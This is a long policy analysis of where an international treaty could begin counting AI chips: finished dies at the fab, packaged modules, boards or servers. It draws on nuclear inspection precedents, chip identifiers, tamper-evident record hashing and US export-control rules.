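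The checks on plant layout are modeled on nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires states to report the design of their nuclear facilities, and inspectors compare the reports with the buildings during and after construction. Hidden rooms are easier to find before the walls are finished, which is a reason to start inspecting the new chip plants in Arizona and Taiwan while they are still being built.

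In Baker's sketch, gate monitoring also covers what comes in, whereas inspectors at Magna had to let vehicles enter freely. At a fab, deliveries may be easier to monitor than what leaves, since the largest chipmaking machines are about the size of a bus. Inspectors could use a size limit for these machines, but they would have to allow for ones that arrive in parts.

Baker believes that one combination of these checks could have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting any given attempt to get chips to undeclared locations. The combination includes instruments on the machines, the methods of finding undeclared machines, inspections of storage sites and data centres, and a waiting period before old chips are destroyed. Watching the gate for outgoing chips is not one of its main parts. The estimate relies on reasoning and nuclear precedents, not on measured detection rates, so a drafter should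 treat it as a reason to run trials.

Baker's cost estimates also assume that inspectors can verify output without stopping production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. The main difficulty is that Baker's instruments and layout checks would put foreign inspectors or their equipment inside some of the most closely guarded factories in the world. The INF Treaty kept inspectors outside the plant, which must have made it easier for both governments to accept. The Soviets' objections to CargoScan, from damage to the product to the storage of data, would probably all come up again. A fab also runs around the clock, so the treaty would have to specify what happens when an instrument fails during production.

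### Who must agree when the plant is in Taiwan

Votkinsk was in the Soviet Union and Magna was in the United States, so each government could admit inspectors to a plant on its own territory. The most important AI chip plants are in Taiwan, so a treaty between the United States and China could not by itself give inspectors access to TSMC's plants there.

The authorities in Taipei would have to consent to inspections, because they control which people and equipment enter Taiwan. TSMC would have to provide access to its buildings and records, voluntarily or because Taiwanese law required it. Its customers would also need a say in what inspectors could see, since inspections could expose their designs. A customer such as NVIDIA could agree to inspections in its contracts, but it could not consent on TSMC's behalf.

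The INF Treaty is a partial precedent. It covered missile bases in allied countries that were not parties to the treaty, including Belgium, Italy and Czechoslovakia. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the rules, and each assured the other that the countries hosting its missiles had agreed to inspections. The United States could seek a similar agreement from Taipei.

Taiwan's status makes this much harder. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States does not formally recognise it as a state. Beijing might object to any document Taipei signed as a government, and Taipei would not accept Beijing's consent on its behalf. Taipei could instead make a separate arrangement with an international inspection body. The IAEA has long inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan, although Taiwan is not a member.

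The choice of inspectors would be just as sensitive. At Votkinsk and Magna, each country sent its own inspectors, and the host could reject individuals. Taiwan is unlikely to let Chinese officials live outside its most valuable factories. It could find an international team more acceptable, but China would then have to trust that team's reports without having its own inspectors at the gate.

Taiwan would also want something in return. The Soviet Union got a monitoring post at Magna even though the plant posed no comparable risk of a disguised missile. The obvious counterpart would be monitoring chip plants in mainland China, which the treaty would need anyway to cover Chinese production. Taipei might also ask for security guarantees or protection for TSMC's trade secrets, but a rule about counting chips cannot provide either.

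## Counting from the finished die

A treaty could start counting AI chips before packaging, when each die passes its electrical test. It could not sensibly start any earlier, because until the test nobody knows how many dies on a wafer work.

One reason to start this early is that few companies make the dies. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, placed a reporting duty on fabs in its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, because only a small number of fabs can make such chips, while the designers and packaging companies they work with are far more numerous. That advantage may not last. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for hardware controls is getting shorter.

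Another reason to count from the finished die is that fabrication fixes what a die can do. A packaging plant can't turn a phone processor into an AI processor, but it can combine modest dies into a powerful product. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that customers could use this to get around its controls. A customer could order dies that look too weak to need a licence, then hire a separate company to package them into something stronger. For example, two dies with 28 billion transistors each make a module with 56 billion. A treaty that started counting at packaging would have no record of either die if the packaging plant were undeclared.

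### What the identifier records

Many complex chips already carry a serial number in the silicon, called an electronic chip identifier (ECID). Naci Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that manufacturers write it into fuses they can program only once, during wafer test. A die therefore has its identifier before it leaves the fab.

The identifier typically records the production lot (a batch of wafers that go through the fab together), the wafer's number and the die's position on the wafer. An entry might read "lot 4471, wafer 12, column 3, row 8". No other die has the same combination, and anyone with the fab's records can trace the die back to its original spot on the wafer. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) describes this as a way to follow a die from the wafer to the customer.

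In 2013 the engineering association IEEE published a standard for storing and reading these identifiers. According to IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of its American branch, the identifier can also record where the chip was made, and designers can add fields for its speed and temperature grade.

To read the identifier later, an inspector connects an adapter to a test port on the circuit board, without removing the chip from its package. The port has four or five pins, and engineers normally use it to check for faults. When the standard came out, IEEE-USA InSight put the cost of the tools at less than $250.

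The inspector needs physical access to the board. At five minutes per chip, reading 100,000 chips would take more than 8,000 hours, so inspectors at a large data centre would have to check only a sample. A bare die has no board to plug into, so inspectors checking a store of dies would need probing equipment like that used in the wafer test, or would have to rely mostly on the manufacturer's records.

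### Fixing the record with a published fingerprint

An identifier is useful only if inspectors have a reliable list to compare it with. Cankaya worries that an employee helping smugglers could remove the diverted chips from the manufacturer's list. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of process secrets. Investigators found that they had taken more than 1,000 photos of confidential material on TSMC screens. Cankaya reasons that insiders with that much access might also be able to change production records.

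Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a short code calculated from its list, called a hash. Changing anything in the list gives a completely different hash, but the hash doesn't reveal what the list contains.

TSMC would calculate the fingerprint with a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of individual entries in pairs until only one is left. The table shows how this would work for a list of four chips. The values are invented, and real fingerprints are much longer.

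| Fingerprint of | Original list | List after someone changes chip C |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| Chip B | 90ab | 90ab |
| Chip C | 2f77 | 8d20 |
| Chip D | e804 | e804 |
| A and B together | 71d3 | 71d3 |
| C and D together | 0b6a | 46fe |
| All four | c94f | 1a35 |

TSMC publishes only the last value, c94f. A year later, an employee changes the entry for chip C to hide that smugglers have taken it. An auditor recalculates the fingerprint and gets 1a35, so the list must have changed. The employee can't cover this up, because other people already have copies of c94f.

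The tree also lets TSMC prove that one chip is on the list without showing the rest. Suppose an inspector finds chip C in a data centre and reads its identifier. TSMC supplies the fingerprint of chip D (e804) and the combined fingerprint of A and B (71d3). The inspector calculates the fingerprint of C, combines it with e804 to get 0b6a, and combines that with 71d3 to get c94f, which matches the published value. For a list of a million chips, TSMC would need to supply only about 20 fingerprints.

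Because identifiers follow a pattern, an inspector who received D's fingerprint could try every possible position on the wafer until one matched. With enough matches, the inspector could work out which dies had passed their test, and therefore the fab's yield. TSMC could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint and keeping that number secret.

Under Cankaya's proposal, TSMC would publish a new fingerprint whenever it added a batch of chips to the list, without disclosing the batch's size. The list would stay private, but inspectors with clearance could see entries when necessary. Cankaya says this would cost practically nothing and notes that the same technique already protects public logs of website security certificates. The essay recommends starting now because a fingerprint published before a dispute is more credible than one published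 during it.

### What the fingerprint cannot show

A fingerprint can reveal that someone changed the list, but it can't recover the original entries, so TSMC or an independent body would have to keep secure copies. The fingerprint also doesn't show where a chip went after it left the fab. Cankaya calls this the harder question, and answering it takes a separate record of who held the chip and when.

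The fingerprint can't show that the first list was complete either. If TSMC had made a fifth chip and left it off, the four-chip list would still match c94f. *Hardware Metering* (2018), a University of Florida slide lecture, explains why chip designers worry about this. The fab has the full design, and once it has made the masks (the templates for printing the circuit), it can produce extra chips cheaply. The designer struggles to track how many chips the fab makes.

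Cankaya considers this scenario contrived because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and then hide them from outsiders and potential whistleblowers. This argument is fairly good for chips that already exist, but much weaker for chips made after a treaty takes effect, because a limit on declared chips creates a reason to leave some undeclared.

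Sampling could catch some omissions. If none of *n* random checks finds a problem, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of problems is below 3/*n*, according to *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen chips in declared data centres and find all of them on TSMC's list, they can be fairly sure that fewer than 1 percent of the chips there are missing from it. But a government that had secretly obtained unlisted chips would probably keep them somewhere else.

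Inspectors would therefore have to compare the list with other evidence, such as the number of wafers that went through the fab. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that no single technique sufficiently protects the integrity of chip manufacturing in general, and recommends several layers of checks with neutral outside verifiers.

A treaty that limits the number of chips would also have to change Cankaya's proposal to hide the size of each batch. Hiding it protects TSMC's business, but inspectors would need that number. TSMC could report the totals to them in confidence and let them check the totals against the list.

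### What is known about TSMC's records

Cankaya infers that TSMC has a complete list, although the essay's title sounds more certain. Cankaya writes that TSMC has one "in all likelihood" and that it would be surprising if the company did not use the standard identifier or one of its own. The essay cites no TSMC document that describes the list, what it covers or how long the company keeps it.

There is good evidence that such records are feasible and commercially useful. The IEEE standard has existed since 2013. Huntley's *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID* describes tracking chips through assembly without an electronic identifier, and lists reasons for companies to track individual chips, including finding the cause of faults and limiting recalls. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a talk in which Prabhu Jayanna of AMD called for a secure record of every major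 manufacturing step and for independent audits. That recommendation to the industry does not establish what TSMC already does.

Cankaya's statement that all modern processors have unique identifiers may also be too strong. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls them "far from universal", although it says they have caught on for complex chips such as processors. AI chips are among the most complex made, so Cankaya is probably right about most of them. Before relying on this, negotiators should ask TSMC and its customers whether every AI die has an identifier, who keeps the list, and how far back it goes. They would have to ask Samsung and the Chinese fabs as well, since TSMC's records cover only the dies it made.

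### Existing rules that reach unfinished chips

Governments already regulate chips before they are complete. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) requires exporters to judge "wafers (finished or unfinished), in which the function has been determined" by the technical limits that apply to the circuits on them, so exporters can't avoid the controls by shipping a wafer before it is cut and packaged.

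The US control list has carried almost the same note under 3A001, its general entry for controlled electronics. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list has it too, so the wording is already used in one part of China, although China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The note is a useful precedent, but treaty drafters could not simply copy it. It concerns whether an exporter needs a licence and doesn't require anyone to count dies. It also doesn't specify when a wafer's function "has been determined", which could be when the fab prints the first layer of the circuit or at some later step. An entry rule needs a definite event, such as passing a named test. The American note also refers to 3A001, while the main US controls on AI chips are in a separate entry, 3A090.

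The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of January 2025 dealt with dies for AI chips more directly. It covered logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. A fab or packaging company that wanted to export such a chip had to presume that it belonged to the most strictly controlled class of AI chips. The company could overcome this presumption with performance figures from a trusted designer. Alternatively, the fab or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule allowed somewhat more transistors in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

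A fab could estimate how many transistors a die has without seeing the design, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. With a process that fits 150 million, a 100-square-millimetre die has at most about 15 billion transistors and an 800-square-millimetre die at most about 120 billion. A treaty could use a similar test to pick out probable AI dies at a fab that mostly makes phone chips. The test would also catch other large processors, and it would miss AI modules built from many small dies unless someone added up the dies in each package.

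The 2025 rule also required fabs to report every quarter how many controlled chips they had sold, with the names of the designers and products. But this applied only to designers not yet on the government's approved list. NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were on that list from the start, so the reports would have left out most American AI chips. A treaty would most need reports on the largest designers.

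Customs classifications also distinguish between types of unfinished chips. FedEx's *Wafer Worksheet* (2024) requires shippers to state what etched wafers will be used for, and lists different codes for processors and memory. The processor code also covers processors not made for AI, so customs data alone could not identify AI wafers.

### Objections to counting dies

The most obvious objection is that a state could reach its limit while many of its dies were still unusable. A bare die can't run an AI model, and a shortage of memory, packaging or power can leave it in storage for months.

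The number of dies sets an upper limit on how many AI modules anyone can build, just as the number of first stages, which START counted, limited how many American missiles could be built. A treaty could count dies as soon as they pass the wafer test but put them under a separate limit from working chips, much as START did with non-deployed missiles. The drawback is that negotiators would have to agree on two limits.

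It may also be unclear which state should be responsible for a new die. When a die passes its test in Taiwan, its designer may be American and its buyer unknown. The treaty could assign the die to the designer's home state until someone sells the finished chip, but that state would then be responsible for large stocks outside its territory. Responsibility is easier to assign later in the supply chain, when more chips have a buyer.

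Companies often sell one die design as several products. They may switch off parts that don't work, or sort dies by speed. NVIDIA's H100, for example, comes in versions with different numbers of active processing units. A simple count of dies would treat the strongest and weakest versions as equal.

The US rule avoids this by measuring performance, using the highest figure the manufacturer advertises for the product. Suppose an 800-square-millimetre die has 100 processing units and, with all of them active, a performance score of 5,000. That exceeds the 4,800 threshold for the strictest class. If the company disables 20 units, the score falls to 4,000 and the die moves into a less strict class. This is a problem for a treaty that starts counting at the wafer test, because the company may not yet have decided which product the die will become.

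The safest default would be to count every die at the full performance of its design and lower the figure later if the owner can show that the disabled parts will never work again. This would overstate the computing power of defective dies, at least for a while, but it would give owners a good reason to supply the evidence, and inspectors would not have to trust a product name. The optional grade field in the identifier could help if the manufacturer filled it in after sorting.

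Many dies also fail, but counting only those that pass the wafer test excludes most of the scrap. A treaty can provide for writing off dies that fail later.

Wafer-scale processors, such as those made by the American company Cerebras, pose a more unusual problem. Each takes up most of a wafer, so the manufacturer never cuts the wafer into ordinary dies. If the treaty started counting chips when the wafer is cut, it might never count these processors. If it counted each one as a single die, it would use up no more of a state's limit than an ordinary die, despite its much larger size.

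A drafter could solve this by starting the count when a chip is tested rather than when the wafer is cut, and by measuring performance or silicon area instead of counting pieces. The US performance score works for a chip of any size because it adds up all the processing units on the chip. Wafer-scale processors are also a reason to start counting at the fab. Cerebras has put memory on the wafer instead of using HBM stacks, so inspectors who watched only HBM supplies and the packaging lines that use them could miss its processors.

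## Counting from the packaged module

Packaging joins processor dies and HBM into one working module, the closest equivalent in the chip supply chain to an assembled missile under START. START counted a missile in its canister as one item, however many stages it had, and a chip treaty could count a module as one item, however many dies it contains.

US export law already treats packaging as the step that turns parts into a single product. It controls HBM separately, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, that control does not apply to memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The control still applies to memory packaged only with a die that controls it. Without the main-function condition, an exporter could have avoided the memory controls by adding a token processor.

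Packaging is also harder to undo than missile assembly. A crew can separate a missile's stages and rejoin them, but the dies in a module are held by thousands of tiny soldered joints, and removing them will probably ruin some of the dies. Since a module is worth more whole than in parts, a treaty can usually assume that it stays whole.

Final test measures the finished product's performance, which no earlier stage can do. A US rule published on govinfo (2026) set conditions for exporting NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China, including that an independent tester in the United States verify the chip's performance. Under a treaty, an independent tester could likewise check a sample of modules and record their serial numbers.

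### Where packaging happens in 2026

TrendForce reported in August 2026 that TSMC runs ten advanced packaging facilities. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) places newer sites at Zhunan, Chiayi and Tainan, and SemiWiki adds one at Taichung. The Tainan site is a former Innolux factory. TSMC plans a second plant there and will use both mainly for CoWoS, according to TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026). Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people in Chiayi county, is becoming one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

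Two or three fabs probably make most AI dies, so inspectors might need fewer posts to watch dies than to watch modules. But that advantage is shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC aims to start mass production of its 2-nanometre process at five facilities in the first year.

The argument for counting chips at packaging plants is that an inspector on a CoWoS line would spend far less time on phone chips than an inspector at a fab.

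Any list of named plants in a treaty would soon be out of date, because packaging capacity is growing faster than analysts expected. In December 2024 a Taiwanese newspaper forecast that TSMC would reach 90,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. By June 2026 investors expected at least 120,000, and TrendForce put the industry total, including outside packaging firms, at close to 200,000. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS and SoIC capacity on AI boom* (2026) reports that AI demand is driving construction of 18 new fabs and advanced packaging facilities worldwide.

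The same investors expected the shortage of CoWoS capacity to narrow from around 20 percent to about 10 percent by the end of 2026. A shortage probably helps inspectors a little, since a plant that secretly packages extra modules has to turn away a paying customer. Once the plant has idle lines, it can package those modules without losing a sale.

### Whether a rack holds 72 items or 144

NVIDIA's GB200 rack contains 72 modules, each with two processor dies. NVIDIA calls a module a "GPU" but at times also uses the word for a single die, and it has changed which of the two it counts.

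In March 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the next rack, Vera Rubin, would be called NVL144, although it would still hold 72 modules. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reports that Huang apologised on stage and explained that the company would now count dies. NVIDIA was still using the new name that October, as HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip* shows. In 2026 it went back to counting modules, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* calls the rack the NVL72.

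| Rack | Modules | Processor dies | What the number in the name counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 144 | Modules |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 (2025 name) | 72 | 144 | Dies |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026 name) | 72 | 144 | Modules |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2025 plan) | 144 | 576 | Dies |

The last row is based on TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington*, which lists four large dies per Rubin Ultra module.

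Suppose a treaty capped a state at 14,400 "GPUs" without defining the word. The state could install 200 Vera Rubin racks if it counted modules, or 100 if it counted dies, and could cite NVIDIA's usage to support either count. Treaty text should use "packaged module" or "die" instead of "GPU".

Modules are easier to count than dies because each one is a separate object with a visible serial number. But a cap on the number of modules favors whoever builds the largest ones. TSMC plans to produce a package in 2028 with around ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce. It would count as one module, the same as a two-die Blackwell.

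A chip treaty could count the modules of each model at the plant and multiply that count by a figure registered for the model, much as START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile.

That figure could be the number of dies or a measure of computing power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses computing power. It prohibits concentrations of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an older NVIDIA chip) outside monitored facilities. One way to convert other chips to this unit is the US performance score, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values the chip multiplies.

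- An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.
- A Rubin module performs 35,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers when training a model, so it scores 140,000.

One Rubin module is then worth nearly nine H100s, and two would exceed the limit of 16.

Performance scores can be ambiguous as well. A US rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that give Chinese-headquartered companies, among others, access to more than 12 million points of this score, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 140,000 per module, one Vera Rubin rack scores about 10.1 million and falls below the threshold. But NVIDIA advertises 50,000 trillion operations a second for running trained models, which would bring the rack to 14.4 million. The US formula takes the highest advertised figure but excludes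 gains from skipping zeros in the data, so whether the rack exceeds the threshold depends on how NVIDIA reaches the higher figure. A treaty body should settle such questions when it registers a chip model, before anyone ships it.

### Linking each die to its module

A treaty that traces dies from the fab and counts modules later needs a way to link each module to its dies. A parent-and-child record does this by listing the module as the parent and its dies and memory stacks as the children. The entries below are invented.

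| Item | Children | Status | Adds to the module count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module M-2001 | Dies D-501 and D-502, eight HBM stacks | Passed final test on June 4 | 1 |
| Module M-2002 | Dies D-503 and D-504, eight HBM stacks | Failed final test, awaiting destruction | 0 |
| Die D-505 | None | In storage, no parent | 0 |

Each die can belong to only one module. If D-501 appears under two modules, someone has made a mistake or copied a record. Each registered model also has a fixed number of dies, so a Blackwell module with only one die on file is incomplete. When a module enters the count, its dies are subtracted from any separate total for loose dies so that the same silicon is not counted twice.

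The record also helps an inspector check a module in the field. Anyone can copy the serial number printed on the outside, but the electronic identifiers inside the dies are much harder to change. The inspector reads them through the test port and compares them with the dies recorded for that module. If the module labeled M-2001 contains D-777 and D-778 instead of the dies on record, someone has probably moved a label from one module to another.

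A plant that packages modules in secret could leave both parent and children out of the record. Inspectors would then have to compare the record with the fab's list of good dies and with memory deliveries. A plant that received 8,000 HBM stacks can have made at most 1,000 Blackwell modules. If it declares 900 modules and cannot show inspectors the other 800 stacks, it will have to explain where they went.

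This comparison works best when the fab and the packaging plant belong to different companies. TSMC often does both jobs, so it may hold both sets of records, and an insider could alter them together. In that case, the memory makers' sales records are the most useful outside check. A neutral verifier could match the records without passing one company's customer list to another, using the kind of privacy-preserving data sharing that Ilhan and colleagues suggest.

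### A US rule that looks at the package

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 foundry due diligence rule is the closest existing model for linking a die's legal status to its packaging. As first published, it gave a fab or packaging company three ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced logic die is a controlled AI chip.

1. An approved or authorised designer supplies performance figures showing that the chip is below the control threshold.
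2. The fab packages the die itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and confirms that the package is below the transistor limit.
3. A packaging company on the approved list, which had 24 names, gives the same confirmation.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The transistor count includes every advanced logic die in the package but not the memory.

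This example assumes a die with 17 billion transistors from a designer that is neither approved nor authorised, and whose location does not rule out the second or third route.

| How the die is packaged | Transistors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, by the fab in Taiwan | 17 billion | Presumption overcome |
| Alone, by a company not on the approved list | 17 billion | Still presumed controlled |
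| In a pair without HBM, by an approved company, for export in 2026 | 34 billion | Still presumed controlled |
| The same pair, for export in 2027 | 34 billion | Presumption overcome |
| In a pair with HBM, by an approved company, for export in 2027 | 34 billion | Still presumed controlled |

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these tests because others can check them. A fab knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging company. Performance is harder to judge from a design file, and the fab's contract may forbid it to analyse the file.

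The text also contains two mistakes that a state could exploit if they appeared in a treaty. It gives a higher limit for packages without HBM in 2027 and from 2029 onward, but no figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit drops back to 30 billion transistors for that year. And one paragraph of the rule as published in 2025 applies the presumption to packages *below* the transistor limits, although the accompanying explanation makes clear that the agency meant those above them.

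The rule was still in force in early December 2026, though the government had changed it twice that year. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers more time. Those based in Taiwan and certain other countries can count as authorised until December 31, 2026 if they agree to the reporting duties. After that date they keep this temporary status only if they have applied for full approval, and only for 180 days from the application.

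The second change took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. According to the Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the second and third routes are now closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which leaves only the approved or authorised designer route.

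According to the same report, the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into dies below the transistor limit and having Korean or Taiwanese fabs make them. A treaty with a fixed limit is likely to face the same tactic. The presumption is worth adopting because it puts the burden of proof on the company that knows what it is packaging.

### Accelerators without HBM

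A treaty proposal on the website If Anyone Builds It suggests that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, among other signs. It expects designs to change, and some chips already lack large HBM capacity. The Groq 3, which Tom's Hardware lists among the main computing chips of the Vera Rubin platform, belongs to a family of processors that keep their working data in memory on the die. NVIDIA announced another specialised processor, the Rubin CPX, with graphics memory instead of HBM.

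The definition of an accountable module should therefore depend on computing power, with HBM as a clue for inspectors. The strictest US class already depends on computing power and has no memory test. A chip falls into it with a score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it also has enough performance per square millimetre.

These chips are harder to find than to define. Like Cerebras's wafer-scale processors, they may never pass through a CoWoS line, and a company could send them to one of the many ordinary packaging plants that inspectors do not watch. Declaring all those plants would cost a great deal, and most of the chips reported would be for phones and cars. It would be simpler to count such designs at the fab as finished dies, just as START set separate entry points for different weapons.

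### Dies packaged outside the treaty

If counting starts at a declared packaging plant, a state could send good dies to a country that has not joined the treaty. For example, if a fab in a member state ships 10,000 dies to a plant in a non-member, and the plant turns them into 5,000 modules, the treaty's total does not change.

This loophole will matter more as packaging spreads. Shu (2026), in *Southeast Asia shifts from test-and-pack to multi-center advanced packaging hub*, reports that the region is moving beyond basic testing and assembly, partly because customers want more resilient supply chains and faster growth in AI chip capacity. Some of the new plants will probably be in countries with no early reason to sign a treaty.

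The simplest fix is to ban exports of advanced dies to undeclared packaging plants. The If Anyone Builds It proposal permits sales of AI chips only to member states. A treaty that adopted that approach would need to define "AI chip" to include a bare die.

A softer rule would count a die as soon as it left for a non-member, at the rate for the most powerful module it could go into. The 10,000 dies would then add 5,000 modules to the sending state's total on the day they crossed the border. Those modules would stay in the total until a declared plant, open to inspectors, reported the finished modules with their serial numbers and die identifiers. This would give the sending state a good reason to use declared plants, but the treaty would still have no control over the modules once they were abroad.

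### Modules that fail final test

A treaty that counts modules only after they pass final test keeps most scrap out of the total, but it also gives a plant a reason to report working modules as failures. If a plant assembles 100,000 modules a month and 97 percent pass, it will have 36,000 failures a year. That is well above the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation, so the plant could hide a serious violation among its reported failures.

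The treaty also needs to define "failure". A module may miss NVIDIA's specification because one memory stack is faulty but still be able to train models at reduced speed, and the manufacturer may sell it as a cheaper product. A module should count as failed only if it cannot reach the performance threshold. The plant should destroy failed modules under observation and record what happened to each of their dies.

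Even then, a plant could avoid the count by never finishing the test. A time limit like START's for silos would prevent this. Packaging and final test normally take about eight weeks, so a treaty could make a module accountable when it passes final test or 90 days after the plant first joins its dies, whichever comes first. If a plant's test line broke, some defective modules would count against its state until the plant repaired the line and destroyed the modules that failed.

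## Counting from the board, the server or the installed machine

A treaty could also count a module only once it is part of a larger machine. Inspectors would then have little need to enter chip plants, but more finished hardware could go uncounted.

| Entry point | What an inspector sees | Number the inspector reads | Where inspectors would go | What can exist uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board leaves its assembly plant | A circuit board with modules under metal heat sinks | The board's serial number | Contract manufacturers, mainly in Asia | Loose modules, dies and memory |
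| A server leaves its assembly plant | A metal case or a full rack | The server's serial number, checked against a list of its parts | Plants of many server makers in many countries | All of the above, plus spare and unsold boards |
| A data centre switches a server on | A running machine at a known address | The server's serial number and the identifiers its chips report | Data centres with AI chips | All of the above, plus servers in warehouses |

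### Boards and the repair trade

The word "board" would need as careful a definition as "GPU". In a common type of H100 server, each module sits on its own small circuit board, and eight of these boards plug into a larger one. A GB200 board carries two modules and a general-purpose processor. One "board" could therefore hold one, two or eight modules, so a treaty that starts counting chips once they are on a board should still count modules rather than boards.

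A more serious weakness is that a well-equipped repair shop can move a module to another board by melting the solder that holds it in place. This is much easier than taking the module itself apart.

There is already a market for such skills. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes around a dozen small companies in China that repair NVIDIA chips the United States bans from sale there. One company in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 for each. Another can repair up to 200 a month and charges about a tenth of the chip's original price. Their work includes finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The report doesn't mention shops moving modules from one board to another, so it is unclear how common that is.

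A board's number proves that a particular circuit board is present. With the manufacturer's records, it also shows which modules the board held when it left the plant, but not whether they are still there. Suppose an owner removes the working modules from 100 registered boards and solders dead ones in their place. The owner has the boards destroyed in front of inspectors, then mounts the working modules on new boards without treaty numbers. The official total falls by 100, but the owner has lost no computing power. To prevent this, inspectors would have to read the identifiers inside the dies before approving the destruction.

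Honest repairs would also change the record. Outside China, NVIDIA usually replaces a faulty chip under a three-year warranty, so the old chip's number would have to be removed from the record and the new one's added. Inspectors might look for sites that replace suspiciously many chips, but there is little agreement on what rate is normal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. But people in the Chinese repair trade told Reuters that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would mean tens of thousands of repairs a year at the same site.

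Many faults need a repair but not a replacement, which partly explains the gap. The Chinese chips may also have had harder use and no support from NVIDIA, and repair firms mostly see the chips that fail. Negotiators should get failure data from several large operators before deciding how many replacements should prompt an inspection.

### Servers and their parts lists

A server is much harder to hide than a board. One with eight modules typically weighs more than 100 kilograms, and a full NVL72 rack weighs more than a tonne. Inspectors at an assembly plant could therefore use a size limit at the gate, as they did at Votkinsk, but the limit would not catch loose boards.

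The contents of a server are also fairly easy to list. The parent-and-child record that links dies to modules could be extended to link modules to boards and boards to servers. Assemblers switch servers on to test them before shipping, and the server's own software can then list the parts inside. This is faster than connecting a cable to every board, but whoever controls the software could falsify the list.

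A better check is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key built into it. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns an answer that only its key could produce. A copied sticker or a recording of an earlier answer would fail this check. The method works only while the chip has power.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy servers directly from NVIDIA, others from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and others through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, but the resellers include many small firms around the world. Assembly isn't limited to the big server makers either, because putting a board into a case doesn't require a large factory. The Shenzhen company that repairs up to 500 chips a month has a test room with space for 256 servers. A treaty would have to define server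 assembly by the work done, wherever it happens, including in repair shops and data centres. Otherwise it would not cover machines built from spare parts.

An American criminal case shows that a server's label may prove little. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people over the alleged diversion of servers to China. Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the final user. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

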